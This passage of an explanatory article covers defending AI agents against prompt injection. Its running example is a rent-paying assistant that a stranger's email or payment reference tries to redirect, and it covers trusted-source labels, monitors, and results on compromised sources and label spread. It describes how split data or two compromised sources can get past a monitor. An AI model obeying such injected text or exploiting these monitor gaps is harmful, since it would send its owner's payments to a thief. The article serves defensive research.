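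A real assistant has far more than three notes, so the result had to be extended. TLC checked every state that satisfied the safety conditions, including states the system could never reach, and found no single step that broke those conditions. Louck then argued by hand that each step is safe for the same reason, whatever the number of notes or sessions. There is no machine-checked proof for every size yet.

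All of this depends on the monitor labelling each source correctly and identifying which notes influenced an action. The second is difficult when a model reads many notes at once. If one note contained the first half of the stranger's account number and another the second half, the model might combine them, and a monitor looking for the full number could miss the connection. Louck leaves the general solution to future work. The guarantees also don't cover false answers that lead to no action, or memory that several agents share.

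### When the fact has to come from an outsider

Most of what an assistant reads was written by outsiders. An assistant that follows a rule against trusting them can still search, summarise and quote their text, because the rule only limits which decisions that text can affect. Costa and colleagues found that, for 95 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks, an agent could choose its steps without its planner reading any untrusted text.

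For banking, the share was only about 56 per cent, and even some of those tasks may need a value from an outsider's text. Paying the rent is one of these. When the account number exists only in an email, someone has to confirm it independently.

Confirmation by trusted sources keeps many such tasks possible. When Louck removed it from the monitor, the share of completed tasks fell from 96 to 77 per cent, while attacks still failed. A company with a supplier register could often find two sources to confirm a payee. A tenant may have only the landlord, in which case the agent's owner would have to approve the new account.

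### When a trusted source is wrong

A statement labelled "trusted" can still be false, because the bank's records may contain a mistake or an attacker may take over a tool that the policy trusts. Requiring two sources limits the damage. In Louck's tests, one compromised source was never enough to misdirect an action, but two independently compromised sources succeeded 67 per cent of the time. Requiring three sources stopped attacks that had compromised only two.

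The sources also have to be actually independent. When the monitor simply counted sources, two services from the same provider got past it 67 per cent of the time, but they failed when it counted each provider only once. Even two separate companies could pass on the same error if both copied it from a third.

Trust can also apply to individual fields. The bank records the amount and account number of a payment, but the sender writes the reference. If the program labels the reference as untrusted, the notice in the stranger's one-cent payment can't change the payee.

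A policy that checks the wrong thing can fail even when the record it relies on is correct. Once the assistant has paid the stranger in April, the bank's history correctly lists that account. A policy that accepts any previously paid account would then allow the theft to continue in May. Accepting only accounts that the owner has confirmed would be safer.

### When everything becomes untrusted

Untrusted labels spread to whatever a model writes after reading an outsider's text, so an agent can be left with very few permitted actions by the end of a long session. Hiding that text from the model in variables slows the spread, which helped FIDES complete more office tasks than an ordinary agent with labels. Labelling each field separately also helps, because the agent can then use an email's date without trusting its body.

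Costa and colleagues mention that a system could also identify the messages that influenced a reply and regenerate the reply from those alone. If the stranger's email wasn't among them, the new reply doesn't need the email's label. Garby and colleagues' programming language lets a program handle a document in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, so the document doesn't affect later steps.

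Long-term memory makes the problem worse because labels can accumulate for months. If the assistant summarises a session containing both the owner's instructions and the stranger's email, the whole summary becomes untrusted. The assistant could avoid this by saving facts separately and taking the owner's facts only from the owner's messages, which Fei and colleagues' gate already keeps apart.

### Who decides which sources count

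The theory gives no rule for deciding whom to trust. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant the labels matched the attacks. A company setting up a rent assistant doesn't know where an attacker will put text.

A defence of this kind can start by treating all text from outside as untrusted, then add exceptions one at a time. A person can review a short list of exceptions, and mistakes in it are easier to find and correct than mistakes in a model's separate judgments of each email. Authentication can support some exceptions. For example, mail servers can often verify which domain sent a message. This would expose some emails that falsely claim to be from a user's landlord, but not one sent from the landlord's own hacked account.

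Louck suggests stricter requirements for riskier actions: two sources for routine actions that the owner can reverse, three or more for large payments or password changes, and the owner's fresh approval for the most serious. For payments, the rent assistant's operator has to decide which sources may name a payee, but it doesn't have to rank every source the assistant might read. It could begin by allowing only the owner's typed messages and the accounts the owner has confirmed at the bank.
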